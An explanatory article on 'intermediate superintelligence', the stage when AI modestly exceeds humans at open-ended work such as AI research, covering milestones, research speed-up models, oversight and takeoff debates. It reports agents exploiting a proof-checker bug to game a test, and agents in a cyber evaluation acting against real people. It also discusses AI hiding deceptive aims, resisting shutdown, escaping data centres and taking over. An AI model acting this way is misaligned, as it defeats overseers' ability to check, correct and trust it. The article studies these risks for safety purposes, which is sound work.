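# Intermediate Superintelligence: The Period When AI Modestly Exceeds Humans at Open-Ended Work

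## What intermediate superintelligence means

Intermediate superintelligence is the stage at which AI begins to do complex, open-ended work somewhat better than skilled people. The most important work of this kind is designing better AI. Vastly superhuman AI comes after this stage and is so far ahead of people that they cannot follow or check its work without help.

Steve Newman set out the idea in *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay in the newsletter Second Thoughts. Newman co-founded Writely, the startup that became Google Docs, and is now chairman and president of the Golden Gate Institute for AI. The essay dates from no earlier than March 2023, since the newest model it mentions is OpenAI's GPT-4 and Newman took up the subject on the day OpenAI announced that model, according to the Roots of Progress Institute's *Steve Newman* page. AI systems of the time still struggled with memory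 and complex reasoning, so he was describing something a long way off.

### Newman's definition

Newman places intermediate superintelligence at the point where AI "begins to modestly exceed human capability across almost all economically meaningful tasks". In a footnote he narrows this to complex, open-ended, real-world tasks, "such as designing better AIs", and contrasts them with the self-contained tasks that language models could already handle.

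The footnote changes the definition considerably by distinguishing open-ended tasks from well-specified ones. An open-ended task is a long piece of real work with no fixed method and no automatic way to grade the result, such as deciding which of twenty possible experiments should get next month's computing budget. A well-specified task has an exact goal and a checkable result, such as writing a program that passes a given set of tests. Computers surpassed humans at multiplication long ago, but people don't count that as the start of superintelligence. Similarly, an AI could get the top score on every exam without reaching Newman's stage.

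Newman defines the stage as a point but mostly treats it as a messy period. He expects AI to handle progressively harder engineering tasks, rather than master every part of its own development in a single generation of models.

Most discussion of superintelligence concerns the final stage, when machines are as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. Newman looks at the earlier stage for two reasons. People must be able to manage systems smarter than themselves by the time it starts. Much of the critical safety work will also probably happen during this stage, when researchers can practise on systems that matter and use AI to help.

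### Good, Bostrom and the feedback loop

Older definitions set the bar much higher. In 1965 I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing, described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) traces the idea of superintelligence to that passage. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would also be better than people at designing machines. It could therefore build a better machine, which could build a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make.

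Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to spread the word "superintelligence", defined it in 1997 as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", a definition that appears in the Alignment Forum's *Superintelligence* entry. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field people care about.

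Newman writes "modestly" where Good wrote "far" and Bostrom "much" and "greatly". Good's argument can still hold, because the loop he described depends on skill at one activity, designing machines. A machine slightly better at this than its builders could already produce a successor sooner than they would have. The loop could therefore start well before anyone builds the machine Good had in mind. But such a small advantage may not be enough to cause an explosion. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical treatment of the loop, an explosion depends on particular conditions.

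The usual name for the loop is recursive self-improvement: AI systems design and build their own successors, which then do the same. It comes in degrees. In a blog post reported by Fortune (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called researchers' use of AI to develop more capable AI "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", and conceded that this differs from an AI rewriting its own code without human help. He added that scientists were already describing themselves as two or three times more productive. That secondhand figure is about individual productivity, whereas a research speed-up is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they would without help from AI. The two can differ because a researcher who writes code three times as fast may wait just as long as before for an experiment to finish.

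The loop also makes AI research matter more than other open-ended work. An AI that modestly beats people at AI research improves the next AI at everything, including tax law, while one that modestly beats people at tax law mostly just makes tax advice better or cheaper. Second Thoughts' *First, They Came for the Software Engineers…* describes the leading AI labs as "intensely motivated" to automate their own work in the hope of starting such a loop.

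Intermediate superintelligence also raises the stakes for alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. The classic worry is a superintelligence whose goals diverge from human ones and whose actions people cannot predict. The worry is more everyday during the intermediate stage, when the system may be doing much of the work on its own successor. If its aims are slightly off, that work may suffer in ways its supervisors miss. The same skills could also help with alignment. A large part of what Newman hopes the stage will bring is automated alignment research, in which AI systems do the research that makes later systems safe.

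### Better, faster or more numerous

An AI could "modestly exceed" humans by doing better work than the best human, by doing equally good work in less time, or by matching people in both quality and pace but costing so little that a company can run thousands of copies. Newman's definition is about capability, which suggests quality, but speed and the number of copies can also serve a lab that wants more research done.

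The AI Futures Project, a small research group that forecasts the future of AI, used to combine all of these into one milestone, the "superhuman coder". *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines this as an AI as productive as a whole AI project would be if its coders were all as competent as its best one, 30 times faster and 30 times as numerous. The milestone was central to *AI 2027*, the group's best-known scenario. The Week's *The god in the machine* summarises the scenario's forecast as one AI system doing the work of 50,000 coders at 30 times their speed. The definition requires the AI to surpass humans only in speed and number, since the quality of its work need only match that of the project's best coder.

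Speed and number are not interchangeable either. In the group's newer model, the value of extra speed is roughly the square root of the value of extra parallel workers:

speed multiplier ≈ √(parallel multiplier)

A hundred times as many coders at normal pace are therefore worth about as much as the original coders working ten times faster.

The advantages need not arrive together. Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the group, ran the model with his own settings. In his run, when AI makes coding labour about ten times faster, its research taste only equals that of the median researcher at an AI company. Research taste here means skill at choosing research directions and at selecting and interpreting experiments. A lab could therefore have superhuman amounts of coding labour but ordinary judgement about what to code. This is a model's output, and the group describes many of the model's parameters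 as intuitive guesses.

AIs may well surpass human researchers in number before they surpass them in ability, since a company that has trained one model can run many copies of it. In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that within a year or two the effective workforce of each leading lab would grow from thousands to tens of thousands, then to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AIs. That forecast could come true even if the AIs were mediocre researchers. But Newman thinks that AIs no more intelligent than people might still be several times as productive, partly because they never tire and partly because a team could copy whichever member had the scarce expertise.

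### The ladder of milestones

Forecasters need a more exact measure than "modestly", so the AI Futures Project defines a series of milestones. It largely avoids the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do almost everything a person can, because people define it so differently. Most of its own definitions are thought experiments about placing a future AI in the present day.

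| Milestone | Definition | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Does all the coding at a leading AI project, replacing the coding staff | With no human coders, the project runs as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. The AI may use 5% of the project's computing power |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Does all AI research and development, making human researchers obsolete | Its research taste matches that of a staff whose members are all as skilled as the top researcher. It may use 1% of the computing power for this, and must also qualify as an automated coder |
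| Superintelligent AI researcher | Stands above the project's top researcher by twice the gap between the top and the median researcher | The same limits on computing power apply |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | Matches or beats the leading human experts across virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, though not all at once |
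| Artificial superintelligence | Stands above the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks | It could automate the same share of remote jobs to that higher standard |

For the gaps, the group imagines drawing endlessly many researchers from the process that produced the real ones, as if from parallel Earths. It finds the percentile that the AI would occupy among them and converts this into standard deviations above the median, written s. A superintelligent AI researcher then satisfies

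s(AI) − s(top human) = 2 × [s(top human) − s(median human)]

The median human is at zero, so the AI must be three times as far above the median as the top human is. If the best researcher in a project is three standard deviations above the median, the AI must be nine above it. No human has ever reached that level, and nobody knows how much better the research would be.

Newman's stage fits roughly on this ladder, though he does not use it. An automated coder falls short of the stage, because people still decide what to build and which experiments to run. For AI research, the stage begins at about the superhuman AI researcher, the first rung at which AI matches the best people at the whole job. The name overstates the requirement a little, since the AI needs only the taste of the best human. On Newman's broader wording, "almost all economically meaningful tasks", the stage begins closer to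 the AI that dominates top experts. Artificial superintelligence lies at the far end of the stage or past it. The superintelligent AI researcher is hard to place, because nine standard deviations does not sound modest, but people might still be able to check its work.

### Uneven ability

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be "strange intelligence", superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and capable of brilliant insight and absurd error within the same domain. Their idea builds on the philosopher Susan Schneider's account of "savant" systems, which far outperform people at some tasks but lack skills that most adults have. They reject the picture that a ladder suggests, in which AI climbs one rung at a time. They call this the linear model because it places every intelligent being on a single scale running from narrow AI through human level to superintelligence.

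Chilson and Schwitzgebel treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and a system can do well in some and badly in others. To give it an overall score, someone has to sort the tasks into types and decide how much each type counts. No sorting or weighting is uniquely correct, so one scheme might put a system above human level while an equally plausible one might put it below.

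This unevenness blurs the start of the stage. When the AI policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, he could point to OpenAI's definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter that Ajeya Cotra edits, replied that the model could not yet do some useful things that people do, such as managing a profitable vending machine. OpenAI's wording is also very close to Newman's, so different writers may describe the same system as general intelligence or as the beginning of superintelligence.

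The end of the stage is unclear in the same way. A system might prove theorems no mathematician can follow but still be unable to run a shop. It would then be vastly superhuman at mathematics but not yet at the intermediate stage in shopkeeping.

This argument is philosophical and includes no measurements of how AI performs at research. It is strongest against definitions that refer to "almost all" or "virtually all" tasks, including Newman's main sentence and the two most general rungs of the ladder. It has less force against his footnote, because a lab can ask whether an AI does the lab's research better than its staff do without ranking minds in general. The automated coder and the superhuman AI researcher are also defined by whether an AI can replace people in a particular job. Yet AI research itself involves several jobs, and Newman lists designing neural networks, gathering data, writing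 software and evaluating results. If a system excelled at three of these but did the fourth badly, the pace of research would be limited by the humans still doing the fourth. The stage would then have begun for parts of the research before it began for the whole.

Uneven ability also limits what any single result can prove. Image-recognition programs can confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such errors to the optical illusions that fool people, because both expose a blind spot without disproving great ability elsewhere. Likewise, an AI's high score on an IQ test is no evidence of broad competence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, go further and deny that any threshold of capability will lead to sudden impacts. Their view is easier to reconcile with a stage that has no clear beginning or end than with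 a single arrival date for superintelligence.

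## How modestly superhuman AI differs from vastly superhuman AI

An AI slightly better than its builders and an AI far beyond them would both count as superintelligent, but they would pose different safety problems. They would differ in whether people can check their work, whether present alignment methods still apply, how much they depend on hardware and institutions that people run, whether anyone can predict their behaviour, and whether people can recover and learn from their failures.

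In *Superalignment*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI alignment researcher, contrasted recognisable human-level systems with "alien, vastly superhuman systems". He thought descendants of existing alignment methods would mostly work for the human-level systems, but that the vastly superhuman ones would need methods nobody had. Less than a year might separate the two, he thought, if AI took over AI research and compressed a decade or more of progress into a short period.

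The "somewhat-superhuman" systems in between correspond roughly to the intermediate stage. A person supervising them would be like a bright high-school student supervising someone with a PhD. With the later systems, the supervisor would be like a first-grader.

### A continuum with a theoretical end

Two years later, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, June 2026) described the same period more formally. It uses AGI for a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. To count as artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and do so perhaps ten times faster.

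Beyond ASI lies Universal AI, a theoretical limit that no real machine can reach. It is the agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, a measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two of the report's authors, devised in 2007:

score(agent) = Σ 2^(−K(task)) × V(agent, task)

The sum runs over every task that a computer could in principle pose. V is the agent's expected reward on a task, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the task, so each extra bit halves the task's weight. Nobody can compute the score. Genewein and colleagues use it to support the idea that intelligence comes in degrees, not to grade real systems.

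The intermediate stage falls between their AGI and their ASI, but so does a system that only equals human experts across a broad set of tasks. They see no need to divide this gap further, so their scale doesn't mark a point at which people would lose the ability to check or predict an AI.

AI could move from modestly to vastly superhuman ability by four routes, which it could follow at the same time: more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm, large groups of cooperating AIs, and recursive self-improvement. The route could affect safety. A million human-level AIs working together might produce far more than anyone could read, even if a person could follow each piece. A new algorithm might produce a single system whose reasoning nobody recognised.

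Seven possible bottlenecks could slow the crossing:

- a shortage of good training data
- the growing demand for money, chips and energy
- the limits of present neural networks
- research that gets harder as a field matures
- an "abstraction barrier", if AI trained on human concepts cannot form new ones
- the difficulty of measuring general ability above the human level
- deliberate slowdown, through regulation or public backlash

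Genewein and colleagues treat the size of each as an open question. With low confidence, they think AI is more likely to stall short of AGI, or to pass fairly smoothly from AGI to a weak form of ASI, than to stop exactly at human level. This forecast doesn't account for an intelligence explosion, which they say nobody can rule out.

### Whether people can check the work

At the intermediate stage, people should still be able to check much of the AI's work, because judging work is usually easier than producing it. Aschenbrenner pointed out that a paper may take him months or years to write, while a reader can tell whether it is any good in a couple of hours (though catching fraud can take longer). AI assistants can help people check more. If a system writes a million lines of code, a person is very unlikely to find the one bad line alone, but can examine it once another AI flags it. Researchers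 call such methods scalable oversight.

These helpers are best at dealing with work that is too long for people to read. Aschenbrenner was less hopeful about work that people cannot understand, such as a model inventing quantum physics when its supervisors know only Newtonian physics. Work that people cannot understand would become the main problem once AI was vastly superhuman.

AI could become superhuman at some skills early. Aschenbrenner expected the first systems able to automate AI research to be superhuman coders already, because an AI that has just reached human level at its weakest skill will have passed that level at others. A weaker checker may also fail to catch a stronger AI's bad behaviour even when the gap between them looks modest. Aschenbrenner noted that GPT-3 could not reliably detect bad behaviour by GPT-4, the next model in OpenAI's main series.

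Well-specified tasks offer a way around this. A person who cannot follow a proof can still trust it if sound software has checked every step. But the software can have bugs. Genewein and colleagues recount an experiment in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one. Others copied the trick, while some agents denounced the cheating and eventually staged a boycott. Open-ended tasks have no such checker, and nobody has built a practical test of general ability above the human level.

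There is a strong argument that if AI exceeds people by enough, they must lose the ability to check its open-ended work unaided. It is much less clear how large that gap would have to be. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models are already becoming harder to oversee.

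### Whether present alignment methods still apply

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that made chatbots usable, depends on people being able to check the model's work. The model tries something, people rate the result, and training strengthens the behaviour they liked and weakens the rest. Aschenbrenner imagined a superhuman system writing a million lines of code in a programming language it had invented. A human rater would not know whether the code contained a security hole, so training could not reward safe code or penalise unsafe code. He saw early signs of this problem in the rising pay of raters. AI companies had once paid crowd workers a few dollars, while expert work on hard science questions cost about $100 an hour.

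During the intermediate stage, the method might still work with help. Expert raters could spend much longer on each example, and good behaviour learned on easy problems might carry over to hard ones. Aschenbrenner and colleagues at OpenAI tested the second idea by having a small model supervise a larger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a superhuman system. The larger model did better than its supervisor but fell short of its own full ability. The result gives some reason for hope when the gap is small but is much weaker evidence about a large one, and Aschenbrenner himself warned against extrapolating from current models to vastly superhuman systems.

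Those later systems might also be built differently. Aschenbrenner expected the first human-level systems to reason in English, which lets people read their thinking and catch bad intentions. He thought their successors would almost certainly reason through internal states that people cannot read, because English is unlikely to be the most efficient medium. Developers would then lose one of their best tools just as human ratings stopped working. He proposed aligning the somewhat-superhuman systems first and having them do the research needed to align more capable ones.

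Genewein and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that developers will solve alignment "to a sufficient degree", which they stress is a working assumption and "by no means a given". Their forecast of a smooth path to weak ASI is therefore about ability, and provides no evidence that people could control the systems along it. They add that alignment could become a bottleneck, since a lab can make little use of an automated researcher it cannot trust.

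### Whether AI still depends on people

At the intermediate stage, AI runs in data centres that people own, on chips they make and with budgets they approve. A company can cut off a system's internet access or shut it down. This dependence also limits speed. A digital researcher may think much faster than a person, but Genewein and colleagues note that it must still wait for ever larger experiments to finish and cannot speed up chip manufacturing at will.

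Some writers see limits on computing power as a source of safety. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, the philosopher William MacAskill called the build-out of computing power "intrinsically slower and more controllable than software progress". He thought a shortage of chips would slow an intelligence explosion and leave more time for alignment.

The shortage may also last. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in his newsletter Import AI that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects robots to take over much of the chip supply chain eventually, but only once the AI transformation is far advanced. Clark was summarising an argument about prices, but it also bears on control, because AI will need human factories and workers until robots can make chips.

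An AI's physical dependence on people gives them control only if they make use of that dependence. An AI that copied itself onto outside computers would still need electricity and chips, but its developer could no longer switch it off. Aschenbrenner recommended keeping advanced systems on computers with no outside connection, but doubted that this would contain a true superintelligence for long. He also expected armies and other critical institutions to adopt AI within a few years because they feared rivals who did, which would leave people dependent on the systems they were supposed to be able to shut down.

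The argument also depends on powerful AI continuing to need enormous amounts of hardware. Steven Byrnes disputes this in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He argues that there is an undiscovered and fairly simple "core of intelligence" that would need very little computing power to train, and cites the human brain as proof that such a thing can exist. If he is right, control over large data centres would matter much less. Nobody has found this core yet, and today's AI does need large amounts of chips and electricity.

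### Whether anyone can predict it

Newman called the intermediate stage a period "where we can at least try to make predictions", and thought that AI might eventually become so capable that prediction is impossible. Predictions should have some success at first, because systems close to today's can be compared with human experts and researchers can extrapolate from earlier models. Genewein and colleagues say that such extrapolations have worked remarkably well for larger models of the same family but have failed in other settings.

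We would lose both aids with vastly superhuman AI, and theory does not replace them. Perfect chess, for example, requires searching more positions than any computer could handle, so even an ASI will never play provably perfect chess. But a program can play superbly with shortcuts, so this limit doesn't help an opponent. For many problems, we may only be able to learn how good the shortcuts are by finding and running them. Genewein and colleagues therefore decline to say whether an ASI could cure all diseases or achieve fusion power.

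Theory offers a rough prediction of what an AI system will do, as distinct from what it can do, and this prediction may apply to systems of any strength. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and impossible to reach after a shutdown, so a capable agent may seek resources and resist shutdown whatever its ultimate goal. AI well below the superhuman level also already surprises people, as the agents with the faulty proof checker did. Predictability therefore seems to decline gradually, and it is a weaker dividing line between modestly and vastly superhuman AI than the ability to check the AI's work.

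### Whether failures are recoverable

Newman hoped that the intermediate stage would bring "wake-up calls", cases of misbehaviour bad enough to make people act but mild enough to survive. Something like this already happens on a small scale. The UK AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how, after AI agents in one of its cyber tests acted against real people, the institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened its controls and then resumed most of the work.

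Failures of more capable AI may leave no chance to try again. Aschenbrenner's examples of failure ranged from a chatbot saying a bad word to a superintelligence escaping its data centre and hacking the military. He warned that if AI moved from one level to the other within a year, the first failures anyone noticed might already be catastrophic. On this view, how much people can learn from the intermediate stage depends largely on how long it lasts.

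Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubt that there will be much of a middle stage to learn from. They are the authors of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they set out the argument in one of its online supplements, *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*

They begin with nuclear fission. In a chain reaction each neutron produces, on average, some number k of new neutrons, so after n generations

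neutrons = starting neutrons × kⁿ

Suppose a reactor starts with a million neutrons, and each generation has k times as many as the last. After a thousand generations, about 43 remain if k is 0.99, and there are about 21 billion if k is 1.01. Adding a little uranium moves k smoothly from 0.99 to 1.01 without starting any new process inside the reactor, but it turns a reaction that dies out into one that runs away.

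Yudkowsky and Soares think intelligence may behave in a similar way. Human brains have much the same parts as chimpanzee brains and are three or four times larger. They grew gradually, but only humans went to the moon. AI could pass a comparable threshold when it gains some missing ability, such as long-term memory, or when AIs become able to build smarter AIs. Nobody knows where such thresholds lie. Waiting to pay attention until AI is slightly better than people at everything would be waiting too long, because AI would already be well past such a threshold.

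Fission shows that a smooth cause can have an abrupt effect, but not that AI has such a threshold, and the human case is a single example with several possible explanations. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that AI, unlike early humans, had some knowledge of language and science from the start, so those advances may not work as thresholds for it. Genewein and colleagues observe that even in a feedback loop, friction usually bends runaway growth into an S-shaped curve long before it becomes infinite. But the curve could still rise a long way before it bends. Newman accepts thresholds in principle. In *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, he notes that early farming had little impact until it fed a tribe better than hunting and gathering did, and suggests that AI may be nearing a threshold in adaptability.

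In another supplement, *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call thresholds "ultimately just a guess", and their case does not depend on them. The catastrophe in their book's fictional scenario comes from AIs not very far above human level. Their main claim is that developers must align AI before it is able to kill everyone, and that the alignment must hold once it is able to. Nobody can safely test the second condition in advance. They compare the problem to choosing a dictator. A country could first make a candidate the mock dictator of a town, but he would know that the townspeople could still beat him up and deny him the job, so his good conduct there would be weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

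Some writers expect partial alignment to end badly, though they accept that alignment need not be perfect and that a designer with a deep enough understanding could build in some tolerance for error. They argue that an AI that behaves well 95 percent of the time while it is weak need not produce an outcome that is 95 percent good once it is strong. A commenter in an online debate about a book that makes this argument expressed it in symbols. Suppose a weak AI's goals lie within a distance δ of humanity's, and it mostly does helpful things. A later, stronger AI's goals lie within δ′, where δ′ is no larger than δ. The second AI is at least as well aligned as the first, but it has the power to remake the world according to the small part of its goals that is wrong. This makes the worry more precise but doesn't prove it, because we don't know how much harm a given δ would do.

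### The gradualist reply

That debate took place under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, a post by Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI. Barak (2025) objected there that there will be many Bobs, because AI companies will release a long series of models, each a little more capable than the last and each doing real work. Bob will be an intern, then a junior employee, then a manager and perhaps a mayor before anyone offers him control of a country. To betray everyone without warning, all these Bobs would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else.

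Barak thinks that is very unlikely. If alignment is failing, he expects a run of visible failures that grow with the models' abilities. He thinks the outcome could still be bad, since people might explain each failure away. In that case, he wrote, humanity would have "had many shots and missed them all".

Several replies accepted that progress would be gradual but denied that this would give enough warning. One commenter imagined an AI whose chance of taking over the world rises by one percentage point a day, and which acts only when the chance reaches 23 percent. Its power grows smoothly, yet for 22 days observers see nothing wrong. Barak answered that this treats AI as a single agent that cares only about taking over, and that with many copies from several companies, some would probably reveal themselves too early.

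Another commenter described a level of ability X, above which AIs can reliably hide their aims, and a much higher level Y, at which they can take over. Researchers can then study only the deceptive AIs below X, which may differ from the rest because they get caught, but the researchers' methods have to work all the way up to Y. Barak agreed that this kind of deception is among the hardest problems to study, but thought current and upcoming models could still teach researchers something useful.

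Barak's argument is strong against the claim that there will be no middle ground. Today's AI agents do misbehave in ways that people notice, and a series of small releases gives developers more chances to notice than a single leap would. His argument is weaker against the claim that lessons from the middle ground will not carry over, because developers cannot tell from the deceptive AIs they catch how many they missed. Fixing the visible failures may even make the AIs' record look better while the hidden ones remain. Jakub Kraus, reviewing the book for Lawfare (2025), called its central thesis unproven and listed what happens before the first superhuman AI among the questions it leaves open.

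Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project also expects fairly continuous progress, but thinks it will be too fast for useful near misses. He said he would be more hopeful if he expected AIs to be caught seizing a company's data centre several times before one succeeded permanently. He asked Barak for examples of failures that would come before the first unrecoverable one and resemble it closely enough to help prevent it. Barak, short of time, gave none, but replied that he expected many companies to release models in quick succession, with smaller differences between successive models than Kokotajlo's *AI 2027* scenario described.

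## Theory: how much a modest edge in ability speeds up research

Whether people have time to learn from early failures depends partly on how much research speeds up once AI is slightly better at it than they are. A small advantage might make little difference, or a large one if it applies at every step of a long project. In an essay in Second Thoughts, Newman gives reasons to expect either outcome.

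### How a small advantage compounds

Newman starts from the way people do large jobs. They break the job into subtasks, break those into smaller ones, and carry on until each piece is simple enough to do in a single intuitive step. A better worker may find a plan with fewer steps, and may also do each step faster. Suppose a weak programmer's plan has twice as many steps as a good programmer's, and each step takes the weak programmer twice as long. The whole project then takes four times as long:

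2 × 2 = 4

Quality can decline in the same way. A program with twice as many components, each using twice as much processing time, may take four times as long to run.

Large projects involve several levels of planning. A research director splits a year's work into projects, a team leader splits a project into experiments, and an engineer splits an experiment into pieces of code. Newman gives no formula for this, but his arithmetic extends easily. If one worker is better than another by a factor r at each of n levels, counting the final execution as a level, then

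advantage on the whole project = rⁿ

A worker who is twice as good at each level is 16 times faster over four levels and about a thousand times faster over ten. The intermediate stage involves smaller advantages. An edge of 20 percent gives a factor of 1.4 over two levels and about 3 over six, but would need 38 levels to reach a thousand. Compounding can therefore turn a modest edge into a substantial one, but it is hard to see how it could produce a thousandfold gain by itself. The formula also tends to overstate the gain, because it assumes that the edge is the same at every level and that nobody has to wait.

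Newman illustrates the model with an old puzzle. Two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other at 10 miles per hour. A fly, travelling at 15 miles per hour, goes from one front wheel to the other, turns round instantly, and keeps flying back and forth until the wheels crush it. How far does the fly travel?

The laborious solution follows each leg of the journey. The fly and the oncoming bicycle approach each other at 25 miles per hour, so the fly covers 15/25 of the first 20 miles, which is 12 miles. By then each bicycle has gone 8 miles and the gap is down to 4, a fifth of what it was. Every later leg is therefore a fifth as long as the one before:

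12 × (1 + 1/5 + 1/25 + …) = 12 × 5/4 = 15 miles

There is a quick solution that doesn't require tracking the fly's turns. The bicycles start 20 miles apart and approach each other at 20 miles per hour, so they meet after an hour, by which time the fly has covered 15 miles.

Someone who spots the quick plan needs only a few easy steps, but anyone who misses it needs five, including summing an infinite series, and gets no answer if they can't do that sum. In one story, the mathematician John von Neumann answered the puzzle immediately. The disappointed questioner guessed that he knew the trick, and von Neumann replied that he had simply summed the series. Newman jokes that he isn't sure how this bears on his theory, but it fits in one respect, since very fast steps can make up for a long plan.

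In the model, AI becomes competent at any one task rather suddenly. Below a certain level of ability, it makes an overcomplicated plan and fails at some of the steps, while slightly above that level it finds a simple plan and carries it out. Newman thought this might explain why GPT-3 and then GPT-4 easily did things their predecessors couldn't do at all. Because tasks differ in difficulty, the jumps come at different times, and AI's progress across a whole field looks more like a series of steps.

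AI should master complex and novel tasks last, because they can go wrong at more levels and have no earlier solutions to copy. It should also bring the largest gains on these tasks once it can do them. A person at the limit of their ability may struggle to find even one solution to a hard problem, whereas a more capable AI might find several and pick the best. AI research includes many problems of this kind.

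The model leaves out the advantages that AIs would have over equally intelligent people. They would be tireless and easy to copy, and they might share memories directly or communicate through fast neural channels instead of written messages. Developers could also train them to be relentlessly focused. Some of these advantages depend on alignment, since an AI that covers up problems or pursues its own interests could be as disruptive as a person who does the same.

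### Why the whole speeds up less than its parts

Much of AI research is routine. Newman mentions a Google paper on medical AI that had 50 authors, of whom only eight to ten were experts in machine learning. If AI speeds up some of the work and leaves the rest alone, a rule from computer engineering called Amdahl's law gives the overall effect. Let p be the share of the time that the faster part used to take, and s the number of times faster it becomes. Then

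overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

If coding takes up half of research time and becomes 10 times faster, the total time falls from 1 to 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55, and research goes about 1.8 times faster. Even if coding took no time, research would only go twice as fast. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to accelerate at least 90 percent of the work.

These numbers are close to what some researchers expected in practice. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, a 2024 study by Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, some participants' descriptions of their work suggested that capable AI agents might automate half of their hours. If the other half stayed the same, their work would speed up by at most a factor of two.

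Newman applied the law to much larger speed-ups in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025). The forecast behind the *AI 2027* scenario assumed that research would go 5 times faster with a superhuman coder, 25 times faster with a superhuman AI researcher, and eventually 2,000 times faster. Newman objected that AI could only produce such speed-ups by accelerating nearly every part of the work, including cleaning data, designing evaluations and managing training runs.

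In the discussion under *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, he imagined that AI research consists of 200 activities and that AI is much better than people at 190 of them. If the last ten make up 1 percent of the work, research can go at most 100 times faster. A commenter replied that even if AIs were only as good as humans at the last ten, they could do them 30 times faster because they would think faster. That would raise the limit to 3,000 times.

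This reply is right about work that consists of thinking. In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Newman conceded that he had misunderstood what the forecast meant by a superhuman AI researcher. He still found the very high speed-ups hard to accept, but said his intuition might be wrong.

### Experiments, copies and a possible ceiling

Faster thinking does not make an experiment finish sooner. Machine learning is an empirical field, and *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* sets out the resulting objection that, past a certain point, having more AIs write code for experiments makes no difference if there isn't enough computing power to run them. Researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* had similar concerns about large experiments. It was unclear whether many small experiments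 could replace them, since some algorithms work well only at large scale.

Better researchers can get more out of each experiment, however, by choosing it well and avoiding subtle bugs. If q is the factor by which each experiment yields more progress, Amdahl's law becomes

research speed-up = q / [(1 − p) + p/s]

Suppose experiments take up half the time, AI makes everything else 10 times faster, and each experiment yields twice as much. Research then goes 3.6 times faster, compared with 1.8 times if experiments yielded the same as before. *AI 2027* relied on this effect to argue that excellent choice of experiments could make up for slow implementation. Newman doubted that good choices could make up for every other bottleneck. He also expected AI to learn to choose experiments well long after it had learned to carry them out.

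A lab could also run more copies of its AI. Newman argues that a million Einsteins on a single project would spend much of their time on routine work or waiting for results. One way to model these diminishing returns is to raise the number of workers to a power below one. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025) in effect uses a power of 0.3 for very large teams, which makes 50 times as many researchers worth only about three times as much. If the same power applied all the way from one Einstein to a million, the million would be worth about 63 times as much as one.

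The same post nevertheless argues for a large speed-up. It compares three imaginary companies that have the same total computing power to spend:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | The median at a leading AI company | Like today's leading companies after rapid hiring | The level of the world's 100 best |

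AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers work 50 times faster than people, so they get 50 years of working time in one calendar year. SlowCorp would presumably achieve much less than NormalCorp, perhaps only as much in a year as NormalCorp achieves in a tenth of a year. AutomatedCorp's lead over NormalCorp is about as large as NormalCorp's lead over SlowCorp, so it should also speed up progress by at least a factor of 10. The post's best guess is a factor of 20, and none of this gain requires an AI to be cleverer than the best human.

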